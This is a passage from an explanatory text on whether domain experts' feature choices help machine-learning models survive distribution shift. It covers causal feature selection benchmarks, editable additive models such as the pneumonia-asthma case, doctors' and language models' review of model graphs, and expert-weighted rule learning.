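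These results weaken the argument that only an expert can find features that survive a change of climate, but there are still some reasons to prefer expert features. Performance varied least across random seeds with the expert features, because their formulas are the same every time, whereas CERA may learn different representations in different runs. A meteorologist can also check relative humidity against a textbook. Nobody has yet worked out what CERA's numbers mean, although Liu and O'Gorman suggest searching for simple formulas that reproduce them.

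The larger difference is that CERA needs data from the warmer climate. It never uses outcomes from that climate, but it does train on its temperatures and humidities, which have to come from a simulation. If the simulated values are wrong, CERA aligns its features with a climate that will not occur. Matching the inputs also does not guarantee that the same inputs will lead to the same outcomes in both climates. The formula for relative humidity requires no data from the future, although Beucler and colleagues did use a warmer simulation to choose among the candidate features.

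Climate scientists can simulate the change they expect, but a hospital replacing its record system has no patient data from the new system until it is running. By then, the old model is already making predictions from empty columns. However, a clinician who has the new system's list of codes can map them to the model's inputs before the switch.

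## Do features chosen by experts generalize better?

Most of the experts described so far kept the information in their data but rewrote it in a more stable form. Experts can also remove information, as when a clinician suspects that a measurement reflects hospital routine and asks the model's builders to leave it out. A popular rule is to keep only the causes of the outcome, but it has done badly in the largest test so far.

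### The argument for keeping only causes

The argument runs as follows:

1. The causes of an outcome keep the same relationship to it in every setting. Smoking harms the lungs everywhere, whereas ashtrays in the home predict lung disease only where smokers smoke indoors.
2. People who know the field know what the causes are.
3. A model that relies only on relationships that stay the same will stay accurate.
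4. So a model limited to the causes should transfer to new settings better than a model that uses every available feature.

To make "stay the same" precise, let P and Q again be the training population and the new one, and write X_I for a chosen subset I of the features. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, call the subset *invariant* if

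P(Y | X_I) = Q(Y | X_I)

This means that cases with the same values of the chosen features have the same chances of each outcome in both populations, even if some values are more common in one population than in the other.

An invariant set can include features that aren't causes. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different on different skin. If the other looks the same, it forms an invariant set with the two causes, and this set predicts better than the causes alone. A set of causes can also fail to be invariant if it leaves out a cause, such as sun exposure.

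*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) sets out the theorem behind the argument. The theorem assumes that the features include every direct cause of the outcome, and that the new setting may change the features but not the process that produces the outcome from its causes. Under those conditions, the model that uses only the causes has the smallest worst-case error over all such changes, however large. The theorem doesn't establish which model will do best on the change that actually happens.

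### An example with one cause and one effect

Suppose Y is the severity of an infection, C is the patient's exposure to the bacteria, and S is body temperature, each on a scale with an average of zero:

Y = C + N

S = aY + M

N and M are random influences, and C, N and M are independent with variance 1. The number a is how strongly the infection raises temperature. In the training data a = 1, but it would be lower in a hospital where most patients have already taken a fever-reducing drug.

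A model that uses C alone predicts Y = C. Its error is N, so its mean squared error is 1 for every value of a.

A model that uses both features can do better in training. When a = 1, S − C equals N + M, and on average half of that sum is N. The best prediction is therefore C + ½(S − C), or ½C + ½S. For any other a, the error of this same formula is

Y − ½C − ½S = ½(1 − a)C + (1 − ½a)N − ½M

and squaring and averaging gives

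MSE = ¼(1 − a)² + (1 − ½a)² + ¼ = 1.5 − 1.5a + 0.5a²

The last column of the table shows the error, 1/(1 + a²), of a model refitted to plentiful data from the new setting.

| a in the new setting | C alone | C and S, fitted at a = 1 | C and S, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 0.38 | 1 | about 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The set {C} is invariant and {C, S} is not, but the model with both features is more accurate as long as a stays between about 0.38 and 2.62. At the lower limit, temperature has lost more than 60% of its response to the infection. The third premise of the argument is therefore wrong as it stands, because invariance keeps the error constant but doesn't make it small. To decide whether to drop temperature, an expert needs to know roughly how much a will change, not only that temperature is an effect of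 infection rather than a cause.

Experts sometimes know that a feature will stop being predictive in a new setting. The skin-cancer classifier relied on doctors' ink marks, which would not help predict cancer in any clinic where nobody had marked the skin. So removing the ink is the right choice, even though the test score will drop.

### A test on sixteen real tasks

Nastl and Hardt looked for such reversals in real data from 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task's data divides naturally into an old domain for training and a new one for testing.

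They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome could hardly affect it. The wider class of *arguably causal* features also included features with a plausible but uncertain effect, and those that both affect the outcome and are affected by it. Some tasks also had *anti-causal* features, which are effects of the outcome.

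In the diabetes task, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

| Task | New domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | A different racial group | 25 | 17 | 4 |
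| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The US South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for changing conditions. They tried 50 settings for each kind and picked the best by accuracy on held-out data from the old domain, as someone without data from the new domain would have to do. The main results required training about 42,000 models.

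In all 16 tasks, the models with all features were the most accurate in both the old domain and the new one, within the margin of error. The models with arguably causal features came next, and those with causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

Using only causal features lowered accuracy without generally making the drop between domains smaller. The causal models' drop was significantly larger than that of the all-feature models in seven tasks. It was clearly smaller only in predicting hospital deaths, where the causal models predicted the more common outcome for everyone, so changes in the inputs didn't affect their predictions.

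In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt found this astounding because, in two of those tasks, the anti-causal features did extremely badly in the new domain on their own. The same pattern appears in the infection example. At a = 0.5, the error is 1.33 with temperature alone, 1 with exposure alone, and 0.875 with both. A model that has both features puts less weight on temperature, so a change in a increases its error less.

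Software that tries to find causes or invariant patterns did not help either. Five causal methods were tested on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. One of the five was *invariant risk minimisation*, which trains a network to find features whose relationship to the outcome is the same in several training domains. Algorithms that infer causes from patterns in data usually returned nothing. When one did return an answer for unemployment, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, although that number is an effect of unemployment.

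### How far can these results be trusted?

Nastl and Hardt had to judge thousands of features and expected to have made mistakes, so they trained another 468,000 models to test whether a few wrong labels could have produced the result. They removed the causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in every task. They also repeated the comparison with a measure of accuracy that gives both outcomes equal weight. The conclusion held with one exception.

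The exception was ASSISTments, an online learning tool, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a problem correctly and the new domain is a different group of schools. Some smaller sets of features beat the full set there, and all of them left out the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a pupil gets the answer right, so the only feature worth dropping in any of the 16 tasks was one that someone choosing causal features would have kept. Nastl and Hardt don't have an explanation for this.

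The strict causal sets are easy to beat, though. The set for predicting deaths in hospital had only five features (age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight), and no intensive-care doctor would design a model that ignored blood pressure and breathing. The arguably causal sets are closer to what an expert would choose, and they trailed the full set by less. In 15 of the 16 tasks, their drop in performance between domains was indistinguishable from the full set's. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a strict causal filter than against expert selection in general.

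Another objection is that many of the benchmark's new domains are other groups of people in the same dataset, who answered the same survey or were patients at the same hospital. Nastl and Hardt point out that if two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same outcomes, then the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the other. Dropping features can then only lose information. In the infection example, this is like a new hospital where a is still 1.

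Their simulations agree with this, since causal features did best only after a strong shift. They conclude that the theory is sound but that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, and they leave it to supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets where those methods do better. They suggest looking at the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk and at the 2008 change of record system in Boston. The Boston case only weakly supports dropping features, however, because the clinicians made those models robust by merging the codes, not by filtering them by cause.

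Social scientists would object to the first premise as well. Nastl and Hardt cite research finding that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California. Class size is a cause in both states, but its effect depends on other conditions that the data may not record. Restricting a model to causal features does not protect it from changes in the strength of their effects.

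### What a few labelled cases can add

The benchmark gave the models no outcomes from the new domain, but a hospital that adopts a model can often check outcomes for a few dozen of its own patients. Kostin and colleagues ask when partial knowledge of causes is useful in that situation, and prove their answers for linear models.

The expert's uncertainty becomes a list of candidate feature sets. In the skin-cancer example, someone who doesn't know whether the second symptom shifts would list the causes alone and the causes with that symptom. The procedure then works in steps:

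1. Train one model for each candidate set on the plentiful old data, and add a model that uses all the features.
2. Split the labelled new cases in half. Fit a fresh model to the first half, and reject every candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If none survive, use the fresh model.
3. Use the second half to combine the surviving candidates into one prediction, reject those too far from the combination, and repeat until nothing more drops out.

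The comparison in step 2 limits the harm the old data can do, so the final model's guaranteed error is at most a constant multiple of that of a model fitted only to the new cases.

The number of labelled cases this takes depends mainly on the margin Δ, the gap in error between the best candidate and the others in the new population. It grows in proportion to 1/Δ, and only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Kostin and colleagues also prove that when there are too few labelled cases for the margin, no algorithm can reliably match the better of two candidates, even with unlimited old data.

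In the infection example, the two candidates are {C} and {C, S}. At a = 0, their errors are 1 and 1.5, a margin of 0.5. At a = 0.5, their errors are 1 and 0.875, so the margin shrinks to 0.125 and telling the candidates apart takes about four times as many labelled patients. But choosing wrongly also matters less at a = 0.5, because it increases the error by only 0.125.

The benefit can be large when the margins are wide. A linear model with d features, trained on new data alone, needs a number of cases proportional to d/ε to get within ε of the best possible error, so halving ε doubles the number of cases. If one candidate is already that good and the others are clearly worse, the number needed is roughly proportional to d, however small ε is.

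A simulation shows when the expert's knowledge matters. It follows the structure of the skin-cancer example, with both causes and one symptom shifting by an amount t, in units of the standard deviation of the random noise. The causes alone have an error of 1, and adding the stable symptom lowers it to 0.5. All four features together have an error of

1/3 + t²/9

The full set therefore beats the best invariant set until t reaches about 1.22, and the causes alone until t reaches about 2.45.

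Kostin and colleagues tested their procedure on this problem with four and then eight labelled cases. They gave it lists of candidates that reflected full, partial or no causal knowledge. For small shifts, the choice of list made almost no difference, because the full model was best and the procedure found it. For large shifts, even the list of every possible subset led to the right answer, because the bad candidates were so far off that a few cases were enough to rule them out. Causal knowledge helped most for medium shifts, where four cases could not rule out the bad candidates and a shorter list had fewer of them. The differences shrank with eight cases.

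The same example shows the danger of knowing only some of the causes. Suppose the builders have two old datasets that differ only in the first cause. Invariant causal prediction, a standard method that keeps the features common to every set that looks invariant in the old data, returns only that cause. When the other cause shifts in the new population, the model leaves it out, so the error becomes 2 + t² and grows without limit. In the team's test on gene activity, the method accepted no set of features, probably because many unmeasured variables affect the genes. The researchers therefore used all 512 possible subsets, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

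### Selecting features that look stable

If causes are hard to identify, a model builder might keep the features whose values look similar across groups. Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, using wristbands that record heart rate, sweating, skin temperature and movement. They wanted a model trained on healthy people to detect stress in people being treated for opioid addiction, whose bodies respond differently before and after their daily dose of methadone.

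The researchers calculated 340 features from each 30 seconds of recordings. They compared healthy people, patients before their dose and patients after it, and kept the 257 features that showed no significant difference in any comparison. They trained one network on these features and another on all 340, both with data from 32 healthy people. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of stressful periods and the share of calm periods that a model labels correctly.

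| Test group | All 340 features | 257 stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Other healthy people | 0.767 | 0.781 |
| Patients before their dose | 0.654 | 0.628 |
| Patients after their dose | 0.688 | 0.685 |

Feature selection helped slightly on familiar data but hurt slightly on unfamiliar data, where it was meant to help. The differences are small and come from few people, so the evidence that selection does harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help.

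The selection test checked only whether the distribution of a feature's values, P(X), differs between groups. A useful feature also has to signal stress in the same way in each group, which depends on P(Y|X). Average heart rate could be the same in two groups even if stress raised it sharply in one and barely at all in the other. Conversely, the test would reject a feature that ran higher in patients all day, even if it rose with stress just as it does in healthy people. With only 14 sessions before the dose and 15 after it, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that no difference exists.

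This was a statistical filter, not an expert's choice, but an expert who judged features by whether they "look the same" in two hospitals would make the same mistake. Ordinary test scores can encourage it, as another experiment in the study shows. When Xiao and colleagues removed all the movement data from their own method, accuracy rose slightly for healthy people and fell markedly for patients. Someone building a model with data only from healthy people would have seen a reason to drop the movement sensor.

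Their own method kept all 340 features and simplified the network instead. It repeatedly identified the connections that mattered for each person in the training data and kept only those that mattered for everyone. Its average accuracy on the two patient groups was 0.750, compared with 0.671 for the ordinary network and 0.656 for the one that used selected features.

### Why transforming a feature differs from discarding it

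Removing features has a poor record in these studies, while the clinical groupings and climate rescalings of the previous section greatly reduced errors. A variation on the infection example helps to explain the difference. Suppose the link between infection and temperature stays the same, but the new hospital's software stores every temperature value at twice its old size. S is now 2(Y + M). The builders have three options:

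| What the builders do with S | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Keep it as it is | 1.25 |
| Discard it | 1 |
| Halve it | 0.5 |

Discarding the feature stops the damage but loses everything temperature reveals about the infection. Halving it returns the error to its original level, because the software changed only how the hospital recorded the information. The Boston record system made this kind of change.

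No such correction is available when a itself falls, as it does with the fever drug. At a = 0.5, the infection moves the temperature half as much while the random variation M stays the same size, so the reading contains less information about the infection. Doubling the reading would also double M, raising the old formula's error from 0.875 to 1.25. Even a model refitted to the new hospital can't get its error below 0.8.

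Selecting causal features can fail even when the expert identifies the causes correctly, as in climate models. Water vapour helps to cause rain, so a causal filter would keep specific humidity, but the network would still fail in a warmer climate, where humidity can exceed the values in the training data. An invariant relationship helps only if the model has learned it for the values it will be used on. Rescaling a feature can keep those values within the training range, which choosing among the raw features cannot do.

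Some evidence from other sciences suggests that well-built features help simple models extrapolate. In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022) tested this on nine datasets, on subjects such as the melting points of compounds, the strength of concrete and the weight of fish. For each split of the data, a program raised the original measurements to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied two to five of the results together. After 500,000 random tries, it kept the product most closely correlated with the outcome. The researchers then compared a straight line fitted to this single feature with random forests and neural networks that used all the original measurements.

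To test extrapolation, the researchers grouped each dataset into clusters of similar cases and held out whole clusters. They divided each model's typical error by the spread of the true values, so 0 is perfect and 1 means the error is as large as the spread.

| Test | Line with one built feature | Forests and networks | Share of comparisons the line won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out cases | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
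| Held-out clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 40% |

The linear model's error barely increased on unfamiliar clusters, while the complex models' error more than doubled. The linear model almost always predicted fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules more accurately than the complex models did.

The comparison favours the line in one respect, because the program chose each feature using outcomes from an extra cluster of data that the forests and networks did not train on. The features also came from random search rather than from experts. An expert can still read the winning formula for concrete, which rises with cement and curing time and falls with water, and judge whether it makes sense. Muckley and colleagues show that a compact formula can extrapolate about as well as a complex model, but they leave open whether experts would find better formulas than a search does.

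Causal knowledge may be more useful for guiding how features are built than for filtering them. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first estimates a diagram of causes from the data and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. The program then learns by trial and error which groups to use and which operations to apply, such as a logarithm or a ratio. It gets a bonus for improvements in accuracy that come from likely causes, but it can still use every feature, so a mistake in the diagram makes a good feature less likely to appear without ruling it out.

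When the researchers disturbed the inputs in controlled ways, models with these features lost about a quarter to a third as much performance as models with features from the strongest competing methods that ignore causes. They also tested the program on American census data, moving from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. It kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. In two of those three moves, features from one leading competing method did worse than the raw data, so building features without guidance can be worse than not building them.

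These results don't contradict those of Nastl and Hardt, who used similar census data, because CAFE can keep predictive features that aren't causes. But the results are limited as evidence about causes. The controlled disturbances were designed to leave the relationships between variables intact, and the supporting theory assumes they stay intact, so neither covers a case like the fever drug. The program's diagram also assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the measured ones, which is rarely true of people's jobs and incomes. Malarkkan and colleagues suggest letting people refine the diagram, which would give domain experts a role they did not have in the tests.

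To transform a feature, an expert has to know what will change and by how much, like the engineer who knows that the new software doubles every reading. To discard a feature, the expert only has to expect that its link to the outcome will mostly disappear or reverse. If the expert can predict neither, the evidence favours keeping the feature and collecting some labelled cases from the new setting.

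## How do experts read and correct a transparent model?

An expert who keeps a doubtful feature can still check what the model has learned from it. This is easiest with a *transparent model*, one whose whole decision rule people can read directly. The cooperative's linear crop model was transparent, but it could only represent the effect of fertiliser as a straight line. Additive models can fit curves, and an expert can still inspect the effect of each feature separately. Other transparent models consist of short rules, which a panel of experts can rate.

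### From a formula to a set of graphs

A *generalised additive model with pairwise interactions*, or GA2M, adds up separate contributions from single features and from pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, E[y] is its probability p, and g turns p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve over one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface over two. If every fⱼ were a straight line and there were no fᵢⱼ terms, the model would be ordinary logistic regression.

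*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) builds the curves from many small decision trees. Each of these trees uses one feature and corrects some of the error left by earlier trees. The trees for age add up to a stepped curve that anyone can plot against age. The algorithm then finds pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error and adds the best few as heat maps. Repeating the training on 100 random resamples of the patients gives each graph error bars. Researchers now often call such models *explainable boosting machines*.

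The algorithm shifts every graph so that its average over the training patients is zero. A height above zero therefore means more risk than average, and a height below zero means less. To work out a patient's risk, a clinician reads one height from each graph, adds them to the baseline, and converts the total back:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues trained, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the score, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. A patient with both, whose other contributions cancel out, has a score of −0.85 and a risk of 30%. Being 40 subtracts 0.27, which on its own lowers the risk to about 8%.

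Clinicians can check whether a graph runs in the direction they expect, whether any sudden jump has an explanation, and whether its shape is based on enough patients. The age graph is flat up to 50 and rises steeply from 66 to 90, which makes medical sense. It also jumps slightly at 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's activity or insurance, and drops after 100, where there are few patients and the error bars are wide.

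The heart-rate graph revealed a fault in the data. It was nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which includes the whole normal range, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate between those values. The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of zero, apparently because zero meant "normal or not measured". At a hospital that recorded normal heart rates, most patients would fall in this gap, where the model has no data. Testing on the held-out patients could not reveal the problem because their records used zero in the same way.

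### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed to be hospitalized. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

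Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that was protecting them.

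The researchers were certain that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The project chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but its builders could correct it by changing one weight.

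Deploying the model would have caused a distribution shift by changing P(Y|X). Patients with asthma would have had the same features but worse outcomes, because they would no longer have received the same care. Testing on held-out data could not have detected this, because the held-out patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 features for 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also trained models on a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

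| Model | AUROC, pneumonia deaths | AUROC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive models were slightly more accurate than the opaque ones on pneumonia and about as accurate as the best of them on readmission, so transparency sacrificed little or no accuracy here. The table has no neural network, but in the 1990s neural networks outscored logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset by about 0.02, compared with 0.014 for the additive model with pairs.

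The pneumonia model had 56 graphs, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs. The asthma graph again showed a lower predicted risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients in these two groups also received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend checking this before changing the graphs.

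An expert can look through 56 graphs in one sitting, but the readmission model had more than 4,000. For a model that large, Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the graphs by importance or looking only at those that contribute most to one patient's prediction. An expert can still miss faults with either method. For example, a pattern that affects only a few patients can be far down a list sorted by importance.

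### Editing a graph after training

Caruana and colleagues propose two ways to repair the asthma graph. An expert can set it to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Setting it to zero leaves the average score unchanged, because each graph averages zero. Redrawing it is closer to the truth, since patients with asthma are at much higher risk without hospital care. But the data contain few asthma patients who went without that care, so the expert has to use medical knowledge to choose the new height.

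Both repairs take place after training. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature, such as asthma, and retraining the model changes the graphs of correlated features.

An invented example shows how this spreads the fault. Suppose intensive care lowers the score of patients with asthma by 0.6, and wheezing has no effect of its own. Half of the wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 10% of the others. A model trained on both features will learn −0.6 for asthma and 0 for wheezing, and an expert who sets the asthma graph to zero removes the whole fault. If the builders delete the asthma column first, wheezing becomes a stand-in for asthma, with an effect of roughly

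−0.6 × (0.5 − 0.1) = −0.24

The model now underestimates the risk for everyone who wheezes, including those who have never had asthma. The error is also harder to spot because it is smaller and now appears in a graph that nobody suspected.

The fault can affect other features' graphs even when the feature is kept during training. Suppose the records mention only half of the asthma cases. Among patients with no recorded asthma, a third of those who wheeze actually have it, compared with about 5% of the others. Even with both columns present, wheezing can lower the score by up to 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.17, and setting the asthma graph to zero doesn't remove this effect. An expert who finds one bad graph therefore has to inspect the graphs of related features too. In the pneumonia model, the graph for chronic lung disease would be an obvious place to start.

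Software can make such edits easier. *GAM Changer*, described in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), lets experts reshape a graph on screen and see how the edit changes the model's behaviour. Engineers have also adopted the approach. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) edits a model that predicts the sideways movement of ground in earthquakes. It modifies the learned graphs of features whose physics is well understood, without retraining the model or changing the rest of it.

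A *monotonicity constraint* is a more automatic kind of edit. It forces a graph to run in one direction. For example, it can ensure that a higher level of creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, never lowers the predicted risk. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a technique that imposes monotonicity and smoothness on finished additive models. A simple way to enforce monotonicity is to average neighbouring steps that run the wrong way. If three steps with equal numbers of patients have heights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the last two both become 0.4.

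The constraint has to be true over a feature's whole range. It would be wrong for body temperature in the pneumonia model, where both low and high values raise the risk. It also fixes only the direction of an effect, not its size. A constraint that asthma must never lower the risk would flatten the asthma graph to zero, although the real risk without treatment is higher. If builders impose the constraint during training, the model can learn the same pattern from wheezing, just as it does when they delete the asthma column.

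Experts can't easily prove that an edit has worked. Held-out patients received the same care as the training patients, so removing the asthma pattern will usually lower the test score slightly. Caruana and colleagues explain how to repair their model but don't test a repaired version on patients who received different care, so the argument for the edit depends on knowing why patients with asthma survived.

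### How well do doctors read the graphs?

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether clinicians can do this kind of review. They trained a model to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay, using intensive-care records from the Boston hospital that changed its software in 2008. They then chose eight of the model's graphs, four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it, and had twelve doctors at a German university hospital study them.

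The doctors read values off the graphs correctly 91% of the time. They also correctly judged 83% of statements about the graphs, such as that a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than one of 30, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Specialists scored 89% and doctors still in specialist training 78%. Despite their errors, the doctors typically described themselves as "certain" that they understood a graph.

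The doctors hardly agreed on which graphs the model should keep. Their agreement score was 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because doctors demand different levels of proof. Some accepted most graphs and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only graphs that matched what they knew. If a hospital asks one doctor to edit a model, the result may depend heavily on which doctor it asks.

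The doctors found jagged graphs and faint heat maps hard to interpret. They also had trouble with correlated features. For example, the Glasgow Coma Scale measures how responsive a patient is by adding up scores for eye, speech and movement responses. The model had one graph for the total and one for each part, so no single graph showed the full effect of a patient's coma score.

Making a model small enough to review can also reduce its accuracy. With 714 features, an additive model had an AUROC of 0.872, about the same as the best neural network on this task. The version prepared for the doctors had 34 features and 68 graphs, and its AUROC was 0.850.

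Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps in typical additive models are too irregular to check against knowledge of the field. His alternative restricts each heat map to a single smooth hill, which may be steeper on one side than the other. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without feature pairs and nearly as accurate as those with them. Nobody has yet shown that experts catch more errors with the simpler heat maps.

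### Language models as readers

Large language models could do some of this reading. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) used them to look for graphs that contradict background knowledge and to suggest explanations and corrections. An additive model's graphs suit this task because software can write each one as a short list of numbers.

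In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) measured how well GPT-4, a leading model at the time, could read such lists. It read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. When they asked it for anything surprising in the creatinine graph of a pneumonia model, it pointed out that the predicted risk fell at very high creatinine levels, where it should rise. It suggested that there might be too few patients at those levels, or that those patients might have received more intensive care. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful.

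A language model might also repeat what it learned about a subject in training instead of reading the graph. To test for this, Bordt and colleagues swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the *Titanic*. GPT-4 described the swapped graph correctly and called the result counterintuitive.

Liu and Yang (2026) ran a more demanding test two years later, with a much newer language model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, they trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, including two explainable boosting machines. They made 24 copies and planted one fault in each. Some copies underestimated the risk of a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible sudden step. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It saw no graphs and could only submit invented patients and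 receive predictions, so the method also works on opaque models.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversal. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the faults found all 24, but they knew which kinds to look for and gave the program a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, although its instructions named the three kinds of problem.

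The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something that was present in the model but too small to count, typically a minor step in a staircase-shaped graph. Audits of the boosting machines produced an average of 22.5 reports each, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression. GPT-6 Astra listed the planted fault first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, so the order of the reports helped when there was a serious fault. But it reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted fault, so an expert still has to check even the first item.

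Surprising patterns were even less reliable as discoveries about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships from the clean models that went beyond established risk factors. Only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

Checking patterns against data from later patients helps catch those that arose by chance, but the asthma pattern would have passed. It would have held in every new group of patients for as long as hospitals kept sending people with asthma to intensive care. To reject it, a reader has to know how hospitals treat these patients and what the prediction is for.

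### Collecting the judgement of many experts

Since individual doctors disagree about what to remove, another approach is to ask many of them and give more weight to the points on which they agree. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, introduced a method for this. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied it to children on ventilators. Their model predicts whether doctors will have successfully removed a child's breathing tube 12 hours later. The method has six steps:

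1. An algorithm trains a set of small decision trees and turns each path through a tree into a rule, such as "age over 75 and systolic blood pressure below 80". A patient either meets all the conditions of a rule or doesn't.
2. A regression gives each rule a weight and penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves a short list of rules.
3. Clinicians see a summary of the patients who meet each rule, next to a summary of all patients. Without seeing the outcomes, they rate on a five-point scale whether that group's chance of the outcome is higher or lower than average.
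4. The researchers rank the rules twice, by the actual frequency of the outcome in each group and by the clinicians' average rating.
5. For each rule, they divide the gap between the two ranks by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings.
6. They retrain the weights, either penalising the rules with large scores more heavily or dropping the worst ones altogether.

Written as a formula, the score from step 5 is

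d = (model rank − expert rank) / standard deviation of the ratings

Digitale and colleagues had 46 rules and 25 clinicians, and the most disputed rule was Rule 45. It covered children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours, were slightly less sedated than average, and had no recent note ruling out a breathing test. None of the training cases in this group ended in successful removal of the tube at the predicted time, so the rule had a model rank of 1, the lowest chance. The clinicians thought these children had a better chance than average and put the rule at rank 43. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.65, so

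d = (1 − 43) / 0.65 ≈ −65

Dividing by the standard deviation means that agreement among the clinicians strongly affects the score. Another rule's ranks differed by only 9 places, but it scored 31 because the clinicians' ratings were so similar (standard deviation 0.29). A rule with a gap of 22 places scored only −21 because the clinicians disagreed.

For the version that penalises rules without dropping them, Digitale and colleagues chose the weights cₖ to minimise

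prediction error + λ Σ |dₖ| cₖ²

where the sum runs over all the rules and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the fit to the data. Rule 45 needs far stronger support from the data to keep a large weight than a rule on which the clinicians and the data agree. This penalty acts on rules that people can read, unlike methods that penalise the explanations of an opaque model.

The method takes little of the experts' time. The 15 clinicians in the original study needed 41 minutes on average to rate 126 rules, which summarised 24,508 intensive-care cases. The clinicians who rated the 46 rules about children typically took 20 minutes.

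### What the disagreements uncovered

The original study used records from the same Boston hospital to predict death in hospital. Gennatas and colleagues investigated the rules with the largest gaps and found two faults in the data, both involving breathing tubes.

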